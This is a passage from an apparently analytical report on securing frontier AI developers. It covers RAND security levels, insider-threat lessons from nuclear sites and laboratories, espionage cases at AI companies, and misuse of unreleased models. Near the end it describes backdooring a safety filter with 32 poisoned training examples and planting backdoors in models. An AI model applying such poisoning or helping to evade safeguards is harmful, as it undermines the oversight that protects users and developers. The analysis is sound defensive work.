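Attackers may also reach a company through its ordinary business systems. In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules under which outsiders may look for flaws in its systems. Cathedral replied that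 it had followed research standards. eSecurity Planet gives both accounts in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

Neither side disputes that outsiders got in through a supplier's software, which is one of RAND's nine categories. A developer can keep weights on separate machines, so the intrusion is not evidence that the outsiders could have reached them. The risk to know-how is more worrying, because researchers discuss their work in messages. If Cathedral's account is accurate, a hostile group with similar tools might have learned something useful without access to the weights.

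Data centres have also been physically attacked at least once. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. A government at war may therefore treat data centres as targets. But because these were general cloud facilities in a war zone, the strikes are weak evidence of whether a government would bomb an AI training site in peacetime.

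### Copying, tampering and destroying

Competitors mostly want to copy a model's weights or the methods used to produce them. So do states that are behind in AI, for the reasons realists in international relations give, and criminals who hope to sell what they steal or demand money to keep it private.

An attacker who tampers with a model wants it to stay in use. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an American model to use in a war. The developer might notice nothing for years, and its profits wouldn't suffer in the meantime.

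Other attackers want to stop the work. A state may fear what a rival's project will produce, a terrorist group may want a spectacular target, and a criminal group may shut systems down until the owner pays. Lisa Thiergart, lead author of the draft SL5 standard, argues in the talk *Security* that states will have much more reason to sabotage each other when AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A project that lost a few weeks at that point might never catch up. Even slow, hidden sabotage could waste enough computing power to put a project well behind.

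Copying and tampering call for different protections. To guard against copying, the developer needs to control what leaves its systems before a theft happens, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Limits on outgoing data work well for protecting weights but don't stop tampering, since an attacker may need to send in only a small piece of code or some corrupted training data. To guard against tampering, the developer has to control what comes in, run only signed code, and regularly compare its systems with a clean reference copy.

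A developer needs guards, spare parts and a second site where work can continue if the first is destroyed. Protecting against destruction conflicts with protecting against theft. A backup of the weights lets a developer recover from a fire or a missile, but RAND lists extra copies as a possible route for attackers. Similarly, keeping an enclave inside one facility makes it easier to guard but also easier to destroy. An encrypted backup with the keys stored elsewhere would reduce the conflict, although the developer would still have another site to protect.

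### Where developers stand

Published estimates put the leading developers around the middle of RAND's scale. In May 2025, Thiergart, who works with the companies, informally guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and some were much lower.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the ratings came from two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify them. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, agreed on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

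According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or the more advanced government-backed hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required. OpenAI's statement in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) is less specific. The company calls model security one of its main priorities and says it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools.

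The two estimates are 19 months apart and differ by less than one level. Each level demands far more work than the one before, so the companies may still have improved their security in that time. RAND also says that judging which level a real system has reached is difficult and controversial. But SL3 is the level meant to stop criminal syndicates, so if the assessments are right, the best-known American developers can't yet be confident of stopping them, let alone a state.

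### Planning for the strongest states

Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, estimates that a programme to build full-scale SL5 sites, which are meant to protect against OC5 attackers, would cost tens of billions of dollars. Suppose it cost $30 billion and cut the chance of a successful theft or act of sabotage by 20 percentage points over the life of the sites. It would pay for itself only if the expected loss from such an attack exceeded $150 billion, since 0.2 × $150 billion is $30 billion.

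A single company would rarely lose that much from the theft of one model, which costs billions of dollars to train. A country could lose far more if the theft gave a rival a lasting military advantage. Nevo therefore expects companies to spend too little on security, because they bear only part of the harm and a company that spends heavily while its competitors don't will fall behind them. The proposed solution is for the government to own the sites and run them with private partners. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

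Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the protection of its weights. The company set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the usual American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months. A six-week delay is about a tenth to a quarter of that lead.

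Theft of the newest model could eliminate the whole lead, at least until the next one was ready. On those figures, a six-week delay is worth it if it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 12 to 23 percentage points. This calculation leaves out other benefits of the delay, such as better alignment. It also assumes the thief has enough chips to make good use of the model.

The more serious doubt is whether SL5 is feasible. If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right, a developer could spend the money, accept the delay and still lose its weights to an OC5 operation. It also isn't clear that a company could keep serving customers from an SL5 site, and Thiergart lists this among the unsolved problems. Some of the spending would still be useful, because measures that fail against an OC5 operation may stop an OC4 one, which the leading states can mount far more often.

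A state that catches up through its own research or through distillation has less to gain from stealing weights, which weakens the case for guarding them so heavily. But Thiergart points out that sabotage would remain a danger even if China caught up, and that other capable states would still have reasons to attack.

The strongest argument for starting now is that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months (Arnold 2025, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*). A developer that waits for proof that a state is trying to steal its weights will be years too late. Nevo proposes developing the tools and prototypes first and deciding later how widely to use them, which need not slow down AI research in the meantime.

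RAND generally advises finishing one security level before spending heavily on the next, but says organisations that need to climb several levels within a few years should begin the slowest measures in parallel. For a developer near SL3, that means closing the gaps a criminal group could use today while designing its next buildings and choosing its next chips to withstand a much stronger attacker. The chips may be the most urgent, because manufacturers settle security features years before the chips go on sale, and a developer that misses that stage can't add them afterwards.

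## What nuclear plants, laboratories and armies learned about insiders

Some outside attacks on an AI developer would depend on help from an insider, such as an engineer who takes a bribe or a contractor who shares a password. Organisations that guard bomb material, dangerous germs or state secrets have faced this problem for decades, and have often handled it badly. Two American nuclear security scholars, Bunn and Sagan (2014), collected these organisations' mistakes in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which they expanded into a book, *Insider Threats*, in 2016.

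### What the nuclear thefts show

According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They think insiders were probably behind the rest too, because in those cases someone removed bulk material without anyone noticing it was missing. A fact sheet from the US nuclear security agency, *Insider Threat to Nuclear and Radiological Materials* (2012), makes the slightly weaker claim that "almost all" known cases involved an insider.

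In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian research institute, stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium without the institute noticing. According to *Insider Threats*, a handbook of case studies (Hobbs and Moran, 2015), he weighed the uranium, kept the accounts and handed the material out to research teams. The institute tolerated processing losses of about 3 per cent. Smirnov took about 1 per cent a month, carrying it home in small vials on some 25 to 30 occasions and keeping it in a jar on his balcony. Police arrested him by chance, along with neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries. An AI developer that raises an alarm only when a large amount of data leaves at once could also miss someone who steals a little at a time.

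Few thefts of nuclear material are known, and those few include only thefts that somebody discovered and a government made public. They don't show how often insiders steal, because nobody has counted the insiders who could have stolen and didn't. They also don't show that outsiders are harmless, since fences and armed guards may be the reason outsiders rarely succeed alone. Outsiders can steal model weights over a network, which is impossible with uranium, so insiders probably account for a smaller share of the danger to weights than to nuclear material.

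### Four cases

In December 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, a former South African fencing champion, planted four mines in the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town, which was still under construction. *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (van Wyk, 2015) reports that the plant had hired Wilkinson without a background check, although he had deserted from the army and disliked nuclear power. He stole a set of building plans and offered them to the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement fighting white minority rule. The ANC vetted him, then asked him to go back and carry out the attack himself.

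Several people at Koeberg had useful information before Wilkinson bombed the plant. He practised by smuggling in bottles of whisky and vodka, and Hobbs and Moran report that a guard caught him at least once but only warned him about contraband. Managers expected the ANC to attack before the reactors received their fuel and thought 16 December was the likely date. Wilkinson set his fuses on the 17th. The guard had no obvious reason to connect a bottle with a bomb, and the responsible minister said afterwards that it was very hard to secure a building site with about 5,000 workers. The explosions delayed the plant by 18 months.

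In 1995 Wilkinson told his story publicly to Beresford in *How we blew up Koeberg (… and escaped on a bicycle)*. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission granted him amnesty in 1999 and found the act "clearly politically motivated". Bunn and Sagan mislead on this point by including Koeberg among incidents that seem to have been messages to management.

The second case is less certain. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The US Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before any trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Bunn and Sagan think the best available evidence points to Ivins.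 They believe he mainly wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat, and therefore in his vaccine work, and probably did not intend to kill anyone.

Whether or not Ivins sent the letters, the laboratory left him in charge of deadly material despite alarming signs. Therapists considered him highly dangerous, but nobody responsible for security reviewed their records. Subordinates reported his bizarre and frightening behavior, and managers did nothing. *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan’s Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (Bunn, 2017) recounts that he emailed a member of his staff about his growing paranoia and imagined the headline "Paranoid Man Works with Deadly Anthrax". The staff member did not report the email. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) suggests that colleagues had known Ivins as an eccentric for so long that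 they stopped noticing.

In November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors at Walter Reed, the army hospital in Washington. An FBI-led task force in San Diego also had emails between Hasan and a suspected terrorist, whom the press identified as the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

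The officers at Walter Reed had several reasons not to act. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the army was short of psychiatrists, and some feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. Hasan was also about to move to Fort Hood, where he would no longer be their responsibility. His formal reviews were all positive, and the more detailed local files stayed behind when an officer changed posts. When the San Diego office asked the task force in Washington to look into the emails, an official there read only the reviews and concluded that Hasan was doing research. Each office then thought the other was watching his messages.

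In August 2014 someone at Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor, opened a locked valve and drained the oil from the turbine. The sabotage caused roughly $200 million of damage and shut the reactor for months. Investigators had not found the culprit by 2018, so nobody can say whether colleagues missed a warning. They also discovered that Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor who had nothing to do with the sabotage, had left in 2012 to fight in Syria. He had passed a security check in 2009 and inspected welds in the plant's most sensitive areas.

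The motive at Doel is disputed. In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams mention a possible link to Islamist extremists, because a terrorist suspect had video footage connected with a different Belgian nuclear site. Bunn thinks a labour dispute is more plausible, since this kind of damage could not release radiation and nobody tried to publicise it. The footage is weak evidence about Doel, so Bunn's explanation seems more likely.

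### How organisations overlook the danger

Background checks can miss threats, though people tend to trust anyone who has passed one. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests, and Boughalab's family says that he became radical only after his clearance. An honest employee can also act under threat, a risk that no check on character would reveal. The Northern Bank in Belfast required two managers to open its vault. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from it, apparently after holding both managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part, but a court acquitted him.

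Warnings often get lost because each department holds only part of the story and has little reason to pass it on, as happened with Hasan. Warnings about Abdul Qadeer Khan were also lost in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges home from work and later used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Hobbs and Moran report that a colleague complained three times that Khan kept restricted documents at his house, but nobody opened an official investigation. When suspicion later grew, his employer moved him to a job without sensitive access. The move alerted him, and he left the country. Khan's case resembles the theft of AI research methods more than most nuclear thefts do, because he took knowledge, some of it in his own notes.

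Grievance is another common factor. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92 per cent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a demotion. Chelsea Manning, an American soldier in Iraq, began copying secret files three weeks after an outburst at a meeting where she learned she would lose her weekly day off. But many insiders have other motives, such as money. Camp and Williams compared seven insider cases at nuclear and radiological sites with ten spy cases, and found that money was a motive in five of the site cases and seven of the spy cases. Some of the sums were modest, as with Smirnov, who wanted a new stove and refrigerator.

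Staff also work around rules that get in their way. At one Russian institute, a nearby building released so much radiation on Thursdays that it set off the American-made detector at the vault, so staff switched the detector off every Thursday, and any thief among them would have known this. At Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium, the security contractor told guards about mock attacks up to three weeks in advance and collected bonuses for the guards' performance. Edward Snowden, who leaked files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, was employed to look for security weaknesses. His site in Hawaii had not yet installed software to detect unusual activity, so he could copy files with simple tools.

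Finally, managers put too much faith in a single safeguard. In one study, testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tried, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspections revealing it. A maker of radiation detectors gave a security expert a sample it was sure its machine would catch, and he carried it through undetected three times out of five. Several safeguards can also fail together. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through the fences at Y-12. The new alarm system there gave so many false alarms that guards had stopped checking them, and the cameras that could have shown the cause had been broken for months.

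### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. Engineers add spare parts so that a machine still works when one part fails. If a guard misses an intruder 25 per cent of the time, two guards working independently will both miss one only about 6 per cent of the time. But guards, unlike spare parts, affect each other's behaviour and can change sides.

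Any guard could be an insider threat, so adding guards raises the chance that at least one is corrupt. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, that chance is about 5 per cent for a force of five and about 18 per cent for a force of 20. One corrupt guard could cause what Sagan calls a *common-mode error*, a failure that can bring down the whole system at once. Guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts in one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites. After death threats in 1984, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi received extra protection against outsiders, and two of her own bodyguards, one of them new to the team, then killed her.

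Guards may also do less when there are more of them, because each expects someone else to check the alarm. Sagan calls this *social shirking*. His third problem is *overcompensation*, in which people who feel better protected take more risks.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's model of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard would reduce the others' effectiveness to 85 per cent of its previous level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops an intruder under each assumption.

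| Number of guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard already does slight harm, and adding a sixth makes the whole force useless. Under Bunn's assumption, extra guards soon stop helping but do little damage. No public data show which assumption is more accurate. Bunn adds that a larger force has enough people to watch each other and may be braver, since some American guards said they would run from an attack they had no hope of defeating. But a site that hires in a hurry may check recruits less carefully.

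Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three ideas. Common-mode errors made extra guards counterproductive and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not cause a backfire. But a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions. Bunn suggested collecting data from mock attacks on real sites, which would be much better evidence as long as nobody tells the guards about the attacks in advance.

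Sagan's warning applies to more than armed guards. An AI developer that requires five people to approve a request for model weights may get five quick signatures, because each person assumes the others have read the request. The requirement also gives five people a part in controlling access.

### Looking for 5 people among 5,000

*Vetting* and *continuous evaluation* are both meant to identify dangerous people. Vetting means checking people's backgrounds before giving them access. Continuous evaluation means repeating checks afterwards, monitoring what people do and taking reports from colleagues.

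Most of the evidence on vetting comes from its failures. Camp and Williams found failed background investigations in four of their ten spy cases. The investigators had missed drug use, criminal records and a false claim about education, all of which a careful check might have found. But a study of spies who got through can't show how many others vetting turned away or deterred. In *Insider Threat* (2018), Edwards, Scott and Rodger of Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory warn against relying too heavily on vetting.

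Continuous evaluation can catch changes that happen after hiring, though some happen within months. A little evidence suggests that reports from colleagues help. Three of the ten spy cases involved an organisation where people readily reported concerns, and two of those three investigations turned out well. None of the seven nuclear cases involved such an organisation. These numbers are far too small to measure an effect. Most of the spies and thieves used access that was part of their normal work, so their actions may not have looked unusual to automated monitoring.

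Even an accurate test can flag far more innocent people than malicious ones when malicious people are rare. If 5 of an organisation's 5,000 staff are malicious, a test that catches 90 per cent of malicious people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would be expected to flag about 250 innocent people and four or five malicious ones.

- Of the 5 malicious people, it flags 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on average.
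- Of the 4,995 others, it flags 0.05 × 4,995, or about 250.

The test therefore flags about 254 people, of whom 4 or 5 are malicious. That is less than 2 per cent, so a person it flags is almost certainly innocent. A flagged person is still about 18 times as likely to be malicious as an average member of staff, so the test has some value, but a flag justifies only a discreet second look.

Suppose the organisation gives those 254 people a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. It would flag about 16 or 17 of them, of whom about 4 would be malicious. The organisation could properly investigate a list that short, but the two tests together would miss nearly one malicious person in five. In practice the tests' mistakes would probably overlap. For example, an anxious but honest employee might fail two lie detector tests for the same reason.

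The same arithmetic weakens a striking figure from Bunn and Sagan, who report that 97 per cent of the computer saboteurs in one study had worried supervisors or colleagues beforehand. The study looked back at people who had already attacked, so the figure does not show how many harmless employees also worry their colleagues. If 20 per cent do, about 1,000 of the 5,000 staff would attract attention, and only about 5 of those would be malicious. Organisations should still act on serious warnings like those about Hasan and Ivins, but most odd behaviour is weak evidence of malice.

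False alarms can also create hostile insiders. If the organisation treated the 250 innocent people as suspects and turned even one in 50 of them against it, it would gain five hostile insiders, as many as it had at the start. So no one should lose their job because of a flag alone, and the follow-up should be quick, private and fair.

Screening for disloyalty also misses insiders who mean no harm. John Deutch, for example, connected a laptop full of highly classified information to the internet at home while he was director of the CIA.

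### Protection without knowing whom to suspect

Because screening will always miss some people, organisations also need measures that apply to everyone, even trusted staff. The *two-person rule* forbids anyone to be alone with the most sensitive material. Smirnov's case suggests it could work, since he waited until he was alone in the room to fill each vial. Camp and Williams list the lack of such a rule among the failures in two of their seven nuclear cases.

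In the 5,000-person example, if managers paired staff at random, a malicious employee would have about 1 chance in 1,250 of getting a malicious partner. But conspirators choose each other, and Bunn reports that in one study of major thefts outside the nuclear industry, cases with several insiders were somewhat more common than cases with one. Pairing staff at random and changing the pairs is therefore safer than letting people pick their own partners, although it does not protect against the kind of coercion used at the Northern Bank.

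*Separation of duties* divides a task so that no one person can both do harm and hide it. Smirnov both handled the uranium and accounted for it, which made it easy to keep his thefts within the permitted loss. If someone else had measured the losses, a steady 1 per cent a month might have stood out. Nine people at Elektrokhimpribor, another Russian nuclear site, got around such a division by working together. They included a production director, the deputy head of finance and several engineers, and as a group they could divert valuable isotopes and hide the loss. Investigators caught them because they bought houses and cars they could not have afforded on their salaries.

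*Least access* means giving people only what their job requires, for only as long as they need it. The spy cases offer some indirect support for this, because Camp and Williams found that most spies took what they could already reach, and that those who tried to reach further often made colleagues suspicious. Tighter limits would therefore reduce what an insider could take quietly and force one who wanted more to take more risks. Khan was cleared only for less sensitive work, but his employer lent him out to translate secret centrifuge documents because it needed his language skills. An AI laboratory in a hurry might make a similar exception for a talented engineer.

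None of these measures has been tested in a controlled trial, or even in a good comparison between sites that use them and sites that don't. The clearest success among the seven nuclear cases came from a radiation monitor that checked everyone. It went off in 2009 when a technician at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, tried to walk out with a piece of gold contaminated with plutonium, and staff did not believe his explanation. No equally simple detector exists for a training method that someone has memorised.

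Caring for staff makes them less likely to turn against their employer in the first place. It includes fair complaint procedures, action against bullying managers, and help with debt, divorce or illness. Bunn and Sagan say that such steps are cheap and can greatly reduce discontent, but that nobody knows how much this discontent adds to the risk of nuclear theft or sabotage. The evidence that these steps prevent attacks is therefore indirect, though they would be worth taking even if they prevented none.

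Caring for staff may also make their colleagues more willing to report concerns. Someone who thinks a report will end a friend's career will often keep quiet, so Bunn recommends making it routine for staff under strain to step back from sensitive work and return later. Bunn thinks the anthrax attacks would probably not have happened if the laboratory had recognised Ivins's illness and got him help. Nobody can test that, and it assumes Ivins was guilty. But the staff member who received the email about paranoia might have found it easier to report it if the likely result had been treatment.

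## Insiders at AI companies: misuse by staff and leaders

AI companies have a much shorter record of insider cases than nuclear plants or intelligence agencies, and the best-known cases involve staff accused of stealing information or trying to. Staff could also sabotage a model or misuse an unreleased one, and a company's leaders could do both on a much larger scale. The evidence for those dangers is mostly experiments and arguments.

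### An engineer who copied files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that, according to prosecutors, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company.

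McConnell (2026), in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, points out that Ding used routine credentials and approved tools such as cloud storage, so the copying could look like ordinary work. There were also signs unrelated to the files. Prosecutors said Ding never told Google about his ties to two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* adds that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his pass at the office while he was promoting his company in China. Comparing his pass records with his travel would probably have exposed this, but companies rarely make that comparison until they suspect someone.

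In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Some news reports from October and November still say he stole for China, which the judge found unproven.

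Other disputes are about staff who change employers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI, claiming that the engineer took confidential files. OpenAI and Apple are in court over similar claims. These claims are weaker evidence than a conviction because they are unproven and come from companies with a commercial reason to make leaving for a rival look risky.

### Recruited and planted agents

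A recruited agent takes a job honestly and later agrees to work for an outsider, while a planted agent takes the job in order to work for one. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, but he may be neither kind of agent.

National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* describes the complaint. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television. Investigators think someone put it there about two days earlier. Cameras allegedly filmed Alfozan checking behind the television on 5 October, though he had no permission to enter the room. Security staff found a similar device in his bag that day.

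Alfozan faces one charge, of intercepting oral communications, and pleaded not guilty on 6 November. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that a judge later released him on a $1 million bond and that the trial should begin in January. Prosecutors point out that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh and that a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the country. His lawyer replies that the official is her brother-in-law, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*.

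AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) notes that the complaint does not allege spying. Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. Even if a jury convicts him, the case may turn out to resemble Ding's more than it resembles espionage.

Twitter provides a clearer example of recruitment. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia, and he received a 42-month sentence. Courthouse News' *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics* describes the indictment. A Saudi official met him on a visit to Twitter's headquarters in 2014, gave him a watch worth at least $20,000 and later paid $100,000 into a relative's bank account. Abouammo managed media partnerships and did not need to write code, because the official wanted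 the email addresses and telephone numbers of the kingdom's critics, which Abouammo could look up.

A second employee, Ali Alzabarah, allegedly looked at the private data of more than 6,000 users. Managers confronted him and put him on leave, and he went to Saudi Arabia before prosecutors charged him. Khan's employer in the Netherlands made a similar mistake in the 1970s.

AI companies now warn their staff about spies who may try to recruit them. A Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in October 2026 describes OpenAI training about a friendly parent at a playground who turns out to be a spy, and about agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target. Randy Watt, a security consultant, says in the article that catching one person means there are "half a dozen out there". Watt's firm sells security assessments, and he gives no evidence for the number. Outsiders can't tell how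 many agents work at AI companies, and the companies may not know either.

### Vetting by nationality

Ding and Alfozan are both foreign nationals, and some officials in the Trump administration see employing Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness. Supporters of vetting by nationality can argue that foreign governments can more easily approach their own citizens, and can threaten relatives still living under their rule. A suspect who goes home may also be beyond the reach of the courts. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, for example.

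But excluding foreign nationals would slow AI companies down and might send skilled people to work for rivals. China supplies much of the world's best AI talent, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals. Screening by nationality would also miss many threats. Abouammo, for example, held American and Lebanese citizenship and spied for a third country.

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 1,000 come from a rival country. Five of the staff are agents, four of them from that country. If the company dismissed everyone from that country because they were 16 times as likely as other staff to be agents, it would lose a fifth of its staff, including 996 innocent people, and still employ one agent.

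Checking for specific ties seems more useful than checking citizenship. A company can ask everyone in a sensitive post about outside businesses, foreign payments and pressure on relatives, and can verify some of the answers. These questions would have been relevant to both Ding and Abouammo, who had different citizenships. The company also has to act on a specific warning about a foreign employee. At Walter Reed, some officers ignored warnings about Hasan partly because they feared that acting on them would look like discrimination.

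### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

Ding took documents about how to build a system. A company can't restrict access to such know-how as tightly as it can to the weights, because researchers need to know the methods they work with. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect, so the most important ideas may also be the easiest to steal.

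To decide which few ideas deserve expensive protection, a developer could ask how large each piece of know-how is, who needs it, where it is kept and whether outsiders can work it out from the finished product. It could also ask how long the secret will stay useful, since some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

The five insight security levels (ISLs) match RAND's five grades of attacker. Each ISL includes the requirements of the levels below it and those of the corresponding security level for model weights. The table gives examples of what each level adds.

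| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders; otherwise mostly the same basics as for weights |
| ISL2 | Individual professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for AI research |
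| ISL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Two people for access to the most sensitive ideas, compulsory holidays, rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships |
| ISL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Government-style clearance, no remote work, nobody in more than one top compartment, living quarters on site |

The table includes compulsory holidays because someone else has to do the job while the usual person is away, and the stand-in may notice what that person was hiding.

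The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about the lower two levels but debated whether the benefits of the higher ones justified the drawbacks. ISL5 would be especially awkward for research, because a good idea often comes from combining two others, and under its rules no one could know two ideas from different top compartments.

The draft SL5 standard's five sensitivity levels for staff are separate from the ISLs, which describe how well a company protects an idea. Grading staff saves money and limits intrusion, because only people in the most sensitive posts face the deepest checks. If a thorough investigation costs $20,000, investigating all 5,000 employees would cost $100 million, while investigating only the 200 who could do the most damage would cost $4 million. Grading works only if the company bases it on what people can actually reach. An administrator with a modest title may be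 able to copy more than a vice-president, and a cleaner may see a whiteboard that most engineers never do.

### What OpenAI's staff said

In November 2026 NDTV carried a Reuters report in which five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that staff had complained about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. The staff had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some were left thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

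Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner titled an internal memo "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

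OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor all of the company's code. It also said that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three of the people said it had not done before. Two people said the company has begun to change its approach, and one said that a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

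The critics are anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms. But OpenAI doesn't deny in its reply that the shared repository exists or that many people could read it. The security firm Hacktron AI says three of its researchers broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and reached the repository from there. If that is right, an outsider who took over an employee's account could see much of what the employee could, so wide internal access also made the company easier to attack from outside.

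Internal AI tools can widen access further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show users material from compartments they have no permission to enter. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An assistant should therefore be able to read only what its user is allowed to read.

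### Misuse and sabotage of unreleased models

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, and that Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. During such periods, employees can use capabilities that nobody outside the company has. Some can also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety training and will help with almost anything. Developers need these versions to find out how dangerous a model could be.

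An employee could use an internal model with weaker safeguards to plan a cyberattack or get help with a biological weapon. The added danger depends on how the model compares with public ones. If it is only slightly better at virology, a malicious employee gains little from having access to it. Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers to measure that difference. They also want regulators to know how many people can use the versions with weaker safeguards, and suggest sending the details confidentially because a published list of defences would help an insider get round them.

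Delaney and colleagues also describe a saboteur who corrupts training data, the tests a model must pass, or the code that trains it. The damage could carry over into later models and be hard to trace. An employee who came to believe the company was endangering the world might feel justified in doing this, much as Wilkinson did at Koeberg.

Insiders could also target the safeguards. In an experiment by Bowers and colleagues, 32 corrupted training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a filter that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content. The filter otherwise worked nearly as well as before, so routine testing could have missed the change. The experiment shows that the method works once someone can alter the training data. How hard it is to alter the data depends on the company, and having a second person review every change would make it harder.

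### Models with a hidden master

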